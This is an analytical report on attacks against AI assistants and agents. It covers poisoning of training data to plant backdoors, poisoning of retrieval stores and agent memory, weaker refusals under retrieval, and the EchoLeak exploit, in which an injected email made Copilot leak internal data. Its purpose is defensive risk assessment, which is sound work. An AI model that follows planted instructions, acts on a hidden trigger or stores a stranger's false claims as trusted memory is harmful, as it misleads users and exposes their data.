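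Hu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the declarations worked better because they taught the model a supposed fact about its environment, and clean post-training teaches an agent how to use tools without correcting that fact. Declarations are also harder to filter out, because they contain no chat transcript to search for.

An attacker who wants an agent to run a particular command appears to need far more documents than the 250 that were enough for the simpler gibberish attack. With ten times as many, 2,500 documents or a rate of 0.0005%, a single run of the largest model with the rare string produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, a much weaker effect. The results in the table took about half a million documents.

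Success also rose with model size. With declarations and file paths, it was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the three models, from smallest to largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern after clean fine-tuning, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights trained on planted comments that favoured one brand over a competitor. Before post-training, poison at 0.1% of tokens raised preference for the favoured brand by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19 in the largest, compared with clean models. Clean fine-tuning reduced these increases to 7.4 and 2.6 points.

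The trends may differ because the two teams studied different behaviours. A brand preference can affect ordinary answers, which post-training changes directly, while a backdoor depends on a trigger that the clean examples don't contain. The teams also used different models, post-training and measures, so neither trend reliably predicts what would happen in a frontier model. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has published such an experiment at that scale.

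Approval tests on clean inputs would not have caught the agent backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, and never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of terminal tasks. A fall in overall quality is also an unreliable warning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that damage to a model's performance on clean text approximately follows Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned fraction of the data, and C and *a* are constants fitted for each model and stage of training. General damage therefore depends on the poisoned fraction, which can be minute in a backdoor attack whose success depends on the number of poisoned examples. However, Halder and colleagues worked with larger fractions than backdoor studies use and did not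 measure backdoors.

### Why removing the bad examples may fail

Each poisoned document in these experiments contains the trigger along with the behaviour or a description of it, so a search of the training data could find the poison. Several newer attacks remove this clue.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait by training on output unrelated to that trait. Banerjee describes the original experiment, in which a teacher instructed to prefer owls generated number sequences, and a student fine-tuned on them also came to prefer owls. This works only if the teacher and student start from the same base model, so an attacker would have to get a developer to train on the output of a compromised version of the developer's own model.

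In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that inspecting training datasets separately can mislead. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A program discarded every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list of integers, so the data contained no German. A student model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student responded in German to 72% of conversational prompts that mentioned the name and to none that didn't.

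Clarke and colleagues suggest that training can link German to either the task or the name, because the two always occur together in the poisoned lists. Training tends to link German to the task of continuing numbers, and that link has no effect in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without any influence of German, so only the name distinguishes the poisoned lists. In a training set of fixed size, the effect peaked when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

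This result limits the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the clean data already included contrasting examples without the trigger. These were harmful requests paired with refusals in the harmful-request experiments, and ordinary questions answered in English in the German one. The result also means that a supplier's batch can pass a developer's trial run by itself and still plant a backdoor once it is combined with the rest of the data.

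*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that lifts a major restriction on subliminal learning, because it works regardless of which model wrote the data and which model trains on it. The attack survived 11 defences that act on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a model acting as a judge could not filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Draganov and colleagues could also use the method to plant behaviour triggered by a password. They recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing the finished model.

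Betley and colleagues introduced inductive backdoors, which exploit the way models generalise. In one of their experiments, fine-tuning on 90 harmless biographical details that together matched Adolf Hitler made a model adopt his persona, though no single detail identified him. In another, they trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When a prompt set the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous aims of the first film's Terminator. Neither the year nor those aims appeared in the training data, so filtering the data for them would have removed nothing.

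Banerjee suggests that a developer with a tamper-proof record of its training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, but it might well catch an ordinary backdoor. It would miss an inductive backdoor if the trigger never occurred in the data.

### Outsiders, suppliers and insiders

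Banerjee and Aarne call pre-training poisoning "spray and pray" because an outsider cannot control whether a document survives filtering, enters the training set or has the intended effect. They think post-training attacks may succeed more often. An insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them, and companies may vet post-training data less strictly because they expect attacks to come from the web.

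| | Pre-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Who can place poison | Anyone who can publish on pages the crawler visits | Mainly employees, contractors and data suppliers |
| Knowledge of the filters | What the developer has published | Possibly complete |
| Chance that an example gets in | About 0.13% per attempted comment, in one simulation | High for someone with write access |
| Examples needed in published tests | 250 for gibberish, about half a million for the strongest agent backdoor | 50 to 90 for a language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo |
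| Clean training still to come | All of post-training | Little or none |

The estimate by Graf and colleagues lets us describe the outsider's uncertainty more precisely. A single comment will almost certainly fail. But if 190,000 attempts each had an independent 0.13% chance of getting through, the number that did would usually be within about 30 of 250, so an attacker could plan quite well.

The attempts wouldn't really be independent, though, because they share a format, so one new rule that strips comments from pages would stop all of them. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in their tests. "Spray and pray" is therefore a fair description of an outsider with one kind of poison and no knowledge of the filters, but it is less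 fair for a patient attacker who can test variants on published filtering tools.

The division into outsiders and insiders also leaves out suppliers. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have hardly studied how practical this is. A contractor may know what the customer wants without access to its network. Ordinary users also have some influence on post-training when a developer trains on their feedback.

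The purchasing firm's own fine-tuning deserves more attention than its small size suggests, because it comes last and no clean training follows it until the next month.

### What the real cases prove

The most cited attempt to influence pre-training data involves Pravda, a Russian network of about 150 websites that has published millions of articles, apparently for AI crawlers to collect. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles entered training data and changed any model. Chatbots sometimes cite the sites when they search the web. In a preliminary study, 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and chatbots referred to Pravda sites almost only on narrow topics with little reliable coverage.

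That study attributes the problem to such gaps in coverage rather than to manipulated training data. NewsGuard, whose report had raised the concern, did not publish its prompts, so nobody can repeat its test. This evidence shows that Pravda is a risk for chatbots that search the web, but not that it is a risk for training.

The jailbreak posts that apparently disabled Grok 4's guardrails are a better candidate for poisoning that worked on a commercial model, but the accounts conflict. Banerjee considers the Grok 4 case an accident and knows of no evidence that Pliny the Liberator, who wrote the posts, secretly poisons public code repositories. *AI Integrity*, which Banerjee wrote with Aarne, cites DeepSeek R1 instead and says Pliny placed malicious text in GitHub repositories that the model trained on. The source for this claim is an account co-written by Pliny, who would get the credit if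 it were true.

There may have been two separate events. In both, a short reference to Pliny's material might have led the model to recall jailbreak text from its training. But a model that searches the web could have found the same text when it received the request, and the user would have seen the same result. To show that the weights contain a backdoor, a tester would have to reproduce the behaviour with search switched off, and preferably show that a version trained without the text behaves differently. Until someone does, these cases are plausible examples of poisoning by public text and weak evidence that a deliberate campaign would succeed.

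Mercor, which supplies training data written by experts, and Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, both suffered break-ins in 2026. A break-in shows that someone gained access, but to call it poisoning, investigators would also have to show that the intruders could write to a dataset or model, that they changed it, and that somebody trained on or deployed the changed version. Investigators can check whether files changed by comparing them with hashes recorded before the break-in, but only if someone stored those hashes outside the compromised system. An intruder who only copied a dataset may still have learned how to write examples that would blend in with it.

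### Questions for the analyst

A firm that licenses a model can't answer all of these itself and should put the first few to the developer.

- Who could add or change examples at each stage, including contractors, websites and people who rate answers?
- Does the developer keep the exact data behind each version of the weights, with hashes from the day of collection?
- What do the filters look for, who knows their rules, and would they pass a well-written document that states a false rule?
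- Which examples did another model write, and who controlled that model and its instructions?
- Has anyone tested each supplier's batch in combination with the other data, as well as alone?
- How many examples could one supplier, user or shared note contribute to a single training run? (A percentage can hide a sufficient number.)
- What clean training follows each point where poison could enter, and does any of it involve the actions the agent will be able to take?
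- Did the tests before approval include the deployed agent's real file paths, company names and tools, any of which could be a trigger?
- If a supplier reports a break-in, can the firm tell which weights used that supplier's data, and does it still have an earlier version to return to?

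## Analysing the retrieval store

The purchasing firm has far more control over the 200,000 documents its assistant searches than over the developer's training data. But an attack on this store works faster than one on the weights, because a poisoned document needs no training run and can take effect as soon as a search returns it.

### How a passage gets into the context

Developers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program first splits each document into passages, often one paragraph each. The embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the search program stores these vectors in an index.

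When the assistant searches, the embedding model also turns the query into a vector, and the search program scores every passage by how well the two match:

score(Q, T) = sim(E(Q), E(T))

Here Q is the query, T a passage, E the embedding model and sim a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The program then copies the *k* highest-scoring passages into the context, where *k* is often five. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the top passages with the query more carefully and reorders them. Others use BM25, an older formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query and needs no embedding model.

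If each of the firm's documents yields ten passages, the store holds two million passages. The assistant receives five of them and cannot detect what the search left out.

### The two conditions for a poisoned document

If the search doesn't return a poisoned passage, the context is the same as it would have been without the attack, and so is the answer. If the search returns the passage but the model disregards it, the attack also fails. The chance of success is therefore a product:

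P(success) = P(search returns the passage) × P(model gives the attacker's answer, once the search has returned it)

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call the two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They also tested texts that met only one condition, using questions from the Natural Questions dataset and a store of Wikipedia passages. Texts that just repeated the question took all five places in the context but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts optimised only to steer the model never reached the top five, and the attacker's answer appeared 2% of the time.

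The researchers required each text in their attack to mislead the model when it was the only passage in the context, which is more than an attacker needs. One document might say that a supplier has moved to a new bank, and another might list account numbers at that bank. Neither would mislead the assistant on its own, so a reviewer who reads documents one at a time could approve both.

Under this formula, a large store gives little protection, because a poisoned passage only has to outscore the fifth-best honest passage for a particular query, however many millions rank below it. Adding documents helps only if they answer the same query well. A new supplier with almost no paperwork in the store is therefore an easy target, much like the thinly covered topics on which chatbots cited Pravda sites.

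### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

PoisonedRAG tested an attacker who could add texts to the store but could not read it or query the language model. In the harder of two settings, the attacker also had no access to the embedding model. The tests used 100 factual questions from each of three datasets. For each question, the attacker picked a wrong answer and added five short texts supporting it.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on agents that retrieve records of earlier tasks and use them as examples. The attacker adds poisoned records to the store that are meant to be retrieved only when the user's request contains a trigger of a few words. The attacker optimises the trigger so that any request containing it maps to an otherwise empty region of the vector space, where the poisoned records also lie. This creates a backdoor in the store without changing the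 model's weights. On requests without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by only 0.74% on average.

| Test | Items in the store | Poisoned items | Retrieval | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 5 per question | 96% | 97% |
| PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 5 per question | 100% | 99% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 5 per question | 89% | 91% |
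| AgentPoison, driving agent | 23,000 | 20 | 78–84% | 55–60% |
| AgentPoison, question-answering agent | 10,000 | 4 | 58–67% | 59–73% |
| AgentPoison, health-records agent | 700 | 2 | 97–100% | 54–69% |

The PoisonedRAG rows are for the harder setting, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. Their retrieval figure is the share of the top five passages that were poisoned. Zou and colleagues tested eight language models in this setting, and success ranged from 88% to 99%. For AgentPoison, the retrieval figure is the share of requests for which every retrieved record was poisoned. Its ranges cover two language models and two types of retriever.

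The PoisonedRAG results come from a setup that strongly favours the attacker. There were five poisoned texts and five places in the context, so the model usually received five passages supporting the same wrong answer and none contradicting it. The attacker also knew each question in advance.

AgentPoison reports an average attack success rate above 80% in its abstract, but only the retrieval average, 81.2%, matches that claim. The average for actual harm to the agent's task was 62.6%, which may still overstate the attack's effect. When the health-records agent ran on Llama 3, it took the attacker's chosen action in at most 22% of the cases where retrieval had succeeded, yet the researchers counted a harmful outcome in 66% to 69% of all cases. The same agent answered only about a third of requests correctly without an attack, so some of the harmful outcomes were probably its own mistakes.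 An attacker would also have to get the trigger into someone's request, which is harder than uploading a document.

### Mixed sources, reranking and repeated searches

A real search usually returns a mixture of clean and poisoned passages. Two of the comparison attacks in PoisonedRAG roughly indicate how such a mixture affects answers. One used false statements without any text added to raise their ranking. On Natural Questions, these made up 48% of the top five passages and produced the wrong answer for 69% of questions. The other used explicit instructions to give the attacker's answer, which made up 73% of the top five but succeeded for only 62% of questions. Both shares are averages, so some questions may have had five poisoned passages and others none. The results still suggest that a plain false statement can work at least as well as an instruction, and a filter that looks for instructions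 would miss it.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests a much more limited attacker, who may add only one poisoned text per question. If the search returns five passages, at least four are then clean. The paper reports that its attack, CorruptRAG, still manipulated answers effectively and outperformed earlier attacks, so an attacker doesn't seem to need to control most of the retrieved passages.

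Splitting and reranking do more to hinder an attacker. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks are much less effective against systems that use both. Splitting may separate the part of an attacker's document that matches the query from the part that misleads the model. Reranking can then push down a passage that had a high vector score but doesn't answer the query. The paper also describes an attack designed for such systems, which succeeded substantially more often across several datasets, retrievers, rerankers and language models. A firm that already splits and reranks its documents is therefore safer against published attacks than the 2024 figures imply, but not necessarily against someone who has studied its settings.

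Researchers disagree about how easily a filter could spot the poisoned text. Zou and colleagues found that filtering by perplexity was insufficient against PoisonedRAG. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which compares 14 methods, lists PoisonedRAG among the methods that produce high-perplexity text and are therefore highly exposed to simple perplexity filters. Differences between the two versions of PoisonedRAG may explain some of the disagreement. One adds fluent text, while the other alters words to raise the vector score, which can leave odd phrasing. An analyst should assume that poisoned documents may be well written.

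An agent that searches repeatedly gives a poisoned passage more chances to appear. If each search had an independent 5% chance of returning one, the chance of seeing at least one in ten searches would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The searches in one task are rarely independent, because the agent bases each new query on what it has just read, so a poisoned passage can also influence later searches. But further searches may turn up documents that contradict the false one, and a careful agent would notice the conflict, so the overall effect is hard to predict. The question-answering agent in AgentPoison remained vulnerable when working through multi-step questions, although its poisoned records depended on a trigger.

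### The retriever as a target

All these attacks only add documents. An attacker can also target the search itself, through the embedding model, the reranker or the ranking rules.

For example, suppose the firm's search program adds 0.05 to the score of every document uploaded in the past month, so that employees see current prices. For a query about payment details, a supplier's genuine contract from last year scores 0.81. A false notice uploaded yesterday scores 0.78, and the bonus raises it to 0.83, above the contract. The rule therefore makes it easier for anyone with access to the upload page to get a false document ranked above a genuine one. A malicious administrator could do more by adding a larger bonus for documents from one source.

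A poisoned embedding model is harder to notice because nobody can read its rules. Like the language model, it may have learned from poisoned data before anyone computed its hash. It could place a chosen document close to all queries about payments, or place the firm's fraud warnings far from those queries. In the second case, the assistant would make a bad payment after reading only genuine documents, and an investigator who examined only the passages in the context would find no malicious text.

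Zou and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to compromise a retriever released by a large technology company. That seems right for the model as released, but a firm that fine-tunes its embedding model on its own search logs exposes it to anyone who can influence those logs. Attackers also don't always need to alter the retriever. AgentPoison's triggers exploit the ordinary behaviour of an embedding model, and triggers that Chen and colleagues optimised on one model generally worked on others, including an OpenAI model they could reach only through its public interface. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret is therefore a weak protection.

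### Weaker refusals with harmless documents

A retrieval store can make a model less safe even if no one has poisoned it. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 language models, first without documents and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by BM25. Another model judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the 11 models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval.

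Llama-3-8B, one of the safest without documents, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. The researchers classed 94.7% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs as safe. With those sets the rate was 7.9%, and with the rest it was 31.5%. The overall rate is the weighted average:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

Unsafe paragraphs were individually far more dangerous, but they were so rare that the model gave more than four-fifths of its unsafe answers when it had been given safe paragraphs. Sometimes it put harmless information to harmful use, as when it used a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added harmful details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources differs so much from the examples in safety training that the model's tendency to refuse doesn't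 carry over.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, going from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe paragraphs. Gemma-7B also looked safe, but mainly because it was bad at finding answers in documents and often refused harmless questions too. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, and the study didn't test vector search.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in agents that decide when to search. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests from one of the study's two sets. Agno and AutoGen are the software frameworks that ran the web agents.

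| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web, Agno | Web, AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 85% |

Every agent refused less often than the same model without retrieval. For Llama, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop, and searching in four steps with ten documents each added little. Instructions to consider ethics before searching and answering usually raised the refusal rate, but seldom to its original level. Yu and colleagues conclude that the drop is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. However, they acknowledge that their agents' instructions to search and summarise may be part of the cause. Qwen's results support that explanation, because they differed greatly between the two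 frameworks even though it had web access in both.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave eight open models real web pages related to harmful requests. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised harmful compliance by 25% on average, compared with no page. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, answers averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page with a tool as part of the request, 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same text into the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request. The differences were small and did not appear in every model.

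*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared documents that contained the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. In all five open models tested, the share of unsafe responses was highest when a document contained the answer. Compared with no retrieval, on-topic documents raised this share clearly in Qwen2.5-7B and slightly in Phi-4, but left it about the same or lower in the other three models. Responses were safest with random documents, perhaps partly because the models couldn't find an answer in them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that refusing for that reason shouldn't count as unwillingness to help with harm.

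These results suggest that relevant retrieved text can weaken refusals, by an amount that depends on the model and on how the agent uses the text. They contradict the broader claim that retrieved text weakens refusals merely by being present. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a reason not to assume that every frontier model has the same weakness.

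A firm still can't rely on tests of the model alone, which can overstate or understate the system's risk. An and colleagues optimised jailbreak prompts against Llama-3-8B without documents and found that most stopped working once retrieval added documents.

### What xAI said about Grok in July 2025

In July 2025 the Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise of Hitler. In a public apology that month, its developer xAI said the cause was an update to code upstream of the bot and was independent of the underlying language model. Old code had been active for about 16 hours and made the bot susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. xAI also identified instructions that encouraged the bot to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

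According to xAI, a software update changed which instructions accompanied public posts that were already reaching Grok. If so, a hash check on the model's weights would have passed throughout the incident. xAI didn't describe a break-in or a poisoned dataset. This account comes from the company responsible, and outsiders don't have the logs to check it. "Independent of the model" can only refer to what changed, because the weights still determined how Grok responded to those posts and instructions. Another model might have responded differently.

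### EchoLeak

Retrieved text can also make an assistant disclose data. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. In 2025, the security company Aim Security demonstrated an attack on it called EchoLeak. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack as the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim didn't have to open or click anything.

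*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an attack chain that began with an email to someone in the organisation. Copilot retrieved the email's text and followed the instructions in it, retrieving other internal data and encoding them in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. The attacker had no account in the organisation and relied on Copilot's permission to read the data.

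The attack had to meet both conditions for a poisoned document and also get the data out. Without an outgoing request visible to the attacker, Copilot might still have gathered confidential material into an answer, but only its own user would have read it. Each part of the chain was an ordinary feature, so a reviewer who examined only the mailbox, the search program or the display of answers could easily have missed the danger.

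EchoLeak showed that a widely used product had a complete path from a stranger's email to a data leak. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no attacks on customers that had used it.

The case also shows why an analyst should look beyond "retrieval" in a catalogue of threats. Truong-Le and colleagues class an attack as retrieval poisoning only if it cannot work without corrupting the store. If the store merely delivers instructions, they class the attack as prompt injection. The purchasing firm has to consider both, since its assistant searches supplier files and can send email.

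### Questions about the store

The purchasing firm could start with the searches made before a payment, where a wrong answer costs the most, and ask the following questions about each.

- Who can add or change a document that this search might return, and does each passage still carry its author and date when it reaches the context?
- How many honest passages compete for the top places, and could one uploader fill them all?
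- Does the ranking reward anything an uploader controls, such as a recent date or repeated words?
- Who trained the embedding model and the reranker, who can update them, and does the firm check their hashes as well as those of the language model?
- Can one session read both outsiders' text and confidential files, and what could it then send out, including by loading a link or an image?
- Did the firm test the model's refusals with its own documents, instructions and search tools in place?
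- Do the logs record which passages each search returned and which ranked just below them?
- After someone deletes a document, how long do its passages stay in the index, and has the agent already copied any of them into its own notes?

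## Analysing persistent memory

When an agent reads from its memory store, a program picks some entries and adds them to the context, much as in retrieval. But the agent writes these entries itself, often from text that strangers supplied, and usually nobody reviews them. If the agent has copied a poisoned document into memory, deleting the document doesn't remove the copy.

### The memory cycle

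Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describe the process with two formulas. They number an agent's sessions *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the content of the memory store after session *t*, and the store starts empty. τₜ is the trace of that session: the user's request, the agent's actions, everything its tools returned and its final answer. U is the step in which the memory software processes the trace when the session ends. It may extract facts, write a summary, merge it with older notes or link related ones. Before each session, the retrieval step ρ uses the new request xₜ to select the notes cₜ, which go into the context with the request. Neither U nor ρ changes the model's weights.

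In the earlier example of the false bank account, U turned the March message into a note, and ρ returned that note before the May payment. The May trace records a completed payment to that account. If U saves this too, by June the store will hold two notes that agree, one of which describes a real transaction.

Yang and colleagues call the survival of the first note "persistence" and the appearance of later ones "propagation". They found both in all five memory systems they tested, even though their software left retrieved notes out of the record it passed to U. When they tuned the attack texts to A-MEM, a system of linked notes, 63% of the sessions that retrieved the attacker's content received at least one later copy. Deleting the March note may therefore leave later copies in memory.

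### How a stranger's text becomes the agent's own knowledge

When the agent reads a web page, the text is marked as tool output. At the end of the session, the memory software typically gives the trace to a language model and asks what is worth keeping. The model might write that the user prefers a certain supplier. Unless the software separately records that the information came from a web page, the tool-output label is lost. In the next session, the sentence appears among the agent's memories or the user's preferences, and some agents put it in the system prompt, next to the owner's instructions.

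Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, argue that current systems have no robust way to track where stored entries came from. They describe four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

- Text in the context tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it.
- The system prompt contains a standing rule, such as to save relevant information, and the model decides what qualifies.
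- The software compacts a long session into a summary when the context fills up or the session ends.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

They trace the danger to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which has no hard boundary between instructions and data and easily loses track of which source a statement came from. Another two are in the prompts, whose rules on what to save are vague and whose compaction instructions don't distinguish trusted sources from others.

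The other five lie in the software around the model. Once the decision to save something is made, it goes into the store unchecked, and all sources share one context. Outsiders can influence when compaction happens by supplying long texts, which fill the context sooner. Nobody inspects new procedures, and some agents keep refining their procedures and treat every step that ran without an error as proven.

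Dash and colleagues derived six classes of attack from these weaknesses and tried them on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. In the table, "used" is the share of stored entries that influenced a later session on a related subject.

| Attack class | Why the agent stores the content | OpenClaw: stored, used | HERMES: stored, used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | The text tells it to | 18%, 44% | 43%, 86% |
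| Conditional command | The text contains an instruction that takes effect when the user makes an ordinary reply, such as agreeing | 68%, 14% | 76%, 93% |
| Repetition before compaction | A claim that recurs in the session looks important to the summariser | 45%, 11% | 85%, 70% |
| Plausible fact | A false statement fits the rule on what to save | 8%, 6% | 65%, 42% |
| False precedent | An invented record looks like a past success | 32%, 12% | 73%, 35% |
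| Planted procedure | The agent turns a task with a harmful step into a skill | Not applicable | 58%, 62% |

HERMES saves information more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. The difference is largest for plausible facts, where multiplying the two shares gives about 27% for HERMES and 0.5% for OpenClaw. The features that make an agent good at remembering also seem to make it easier to poison.

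Both agents ran on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, Slack and web tests, the researchers put the malicious text directly in the context, labelled as external data, instead of having the agent fetch it. The percentages are therefore less useful than the comparison between the two designs.

Plausible facts and false precedents are also hard to filter because they contain no command. The best of four prompt-injection detectors caught 84% of the attacks that used recognisable commands or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. Yang and colleagues cite another benchmark, MemPoison, to note that some records are harmless until the agent retrieves them together.

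### The access that early attacks needed

The attacker in AgentPoison, described earlier, writes records directly into the store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that doesn't require this access. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions.

One target was a medical agent that looks up patients' records and keeps its past answers as examples. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data are now stored under patient B. If the agent accepts this, it looks up B and saves the question with its reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the added claim, and the agent supplies the missing part by imitating its saved answers. Eventually the agent's memory contains an ordinary question about A, paired with reasoning that leads to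 B. When a doctor asks about A, the search may return this record as an example, and the agent may report B's prescriptions.

Dong and colleagues tested three types of agent running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended reasoning, which could then be stored in memory, and 76.8% of later questions about the target triggered that reasoning. The second rate ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped patients to 98.9% when it swapped products in a simulated web shop.

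MINJA assumes that all users share one memory. Dong and colleagues say shared memory is common in agent frameworks, and that an attacker could still take over someone's account where memories are separate. The purchasing firm's team memories would meet this condition only for an attacker who is on the team or using a member's account.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that exploits agents' tendency to imitate their past successes. The attacker supplies a documentation file, such as a software project's README. The target was DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o that executes code it finds in documentation. The code in the file built a memory store with 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones, which presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as proven practice. Twelve ordinary queries then returned 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%)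 were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9.1% of the store.

This shows that well-written false experiences can make up a disproportionate share of search results. Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the unsafe habits, but the results they report measure only retrieval. The attacker also supplied the 100 ordinary records, and so controlled what the false ones competed with. An agent that runs a stranger's code also faces a more immediate risk than false memories, since the same code could steal its files.

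### The objection that the memories were empty

The MINJA experiments started with at most four records in the memory store. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested MINJA's patient-swap attack on a health-record agent whose memory already held some legitimate records. The last two columns show how often the attack succeeded with each model.

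| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate records were enough to stop most attacks, and only two of them concerned the targeted patient. Retrieving more records per question made it more likely that poisoned ones would be among them. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system, which could easily hold millions of records.

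That goes further than their experiment supports. They used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. Their agent compared questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, while many memory systems search by meaning. Their attacker asked two to four questions, compared with fifteen in MINJA's medical tests. Asking four questions instead of two made little difference, but they did not test an attacker who asked more than four.

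Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless questions that other users asked during the attack. Raising it from 25 to 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for swapped medicines and from 98.9% to 97.8% in the web shop. They suspect that questions about patients are so short and alike that records about other patients crowd out the poisoned ones. As in a retrieval store, the size of the memory matters less than how many harmless entries could be retrieved for the same question.

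*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an earlier attack using tool output worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that simply removes duplicates would have stopped it.

Sunil and colleagues also tested a filter that uses a model to help score how trustworthy each new memory is. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each a perfect score, but 54 of the 82 were malicious. Legitimate memories already in the store may protect an agent better than such a filter, though a newly installed agent won't have any.

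### Sleeper memories

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker with much less access, who cannot see the user's memory or take part in any conversation. The attacker can only prepare a document that the user later gives to the assistant. The document contains text meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. Pulipaka and colleagues call this sleeper memory poisoning because the memory may have no effect until a later conversation involves its subject.

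The researchers had one language model write attack texts and another criticise the failures until they had a template that worked across many documents and false memories. They tested it on 700 combinations. In 500, the false memory concerned preferences, beliefs or conversational behaviour, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where to send files. The table shows the results for assistants that save memories with their own tool. The last two columns cover action memories that were already in the context.

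| Model | Stored, behaviour | Stored, actions | Used, related request | Used, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% | 11% |

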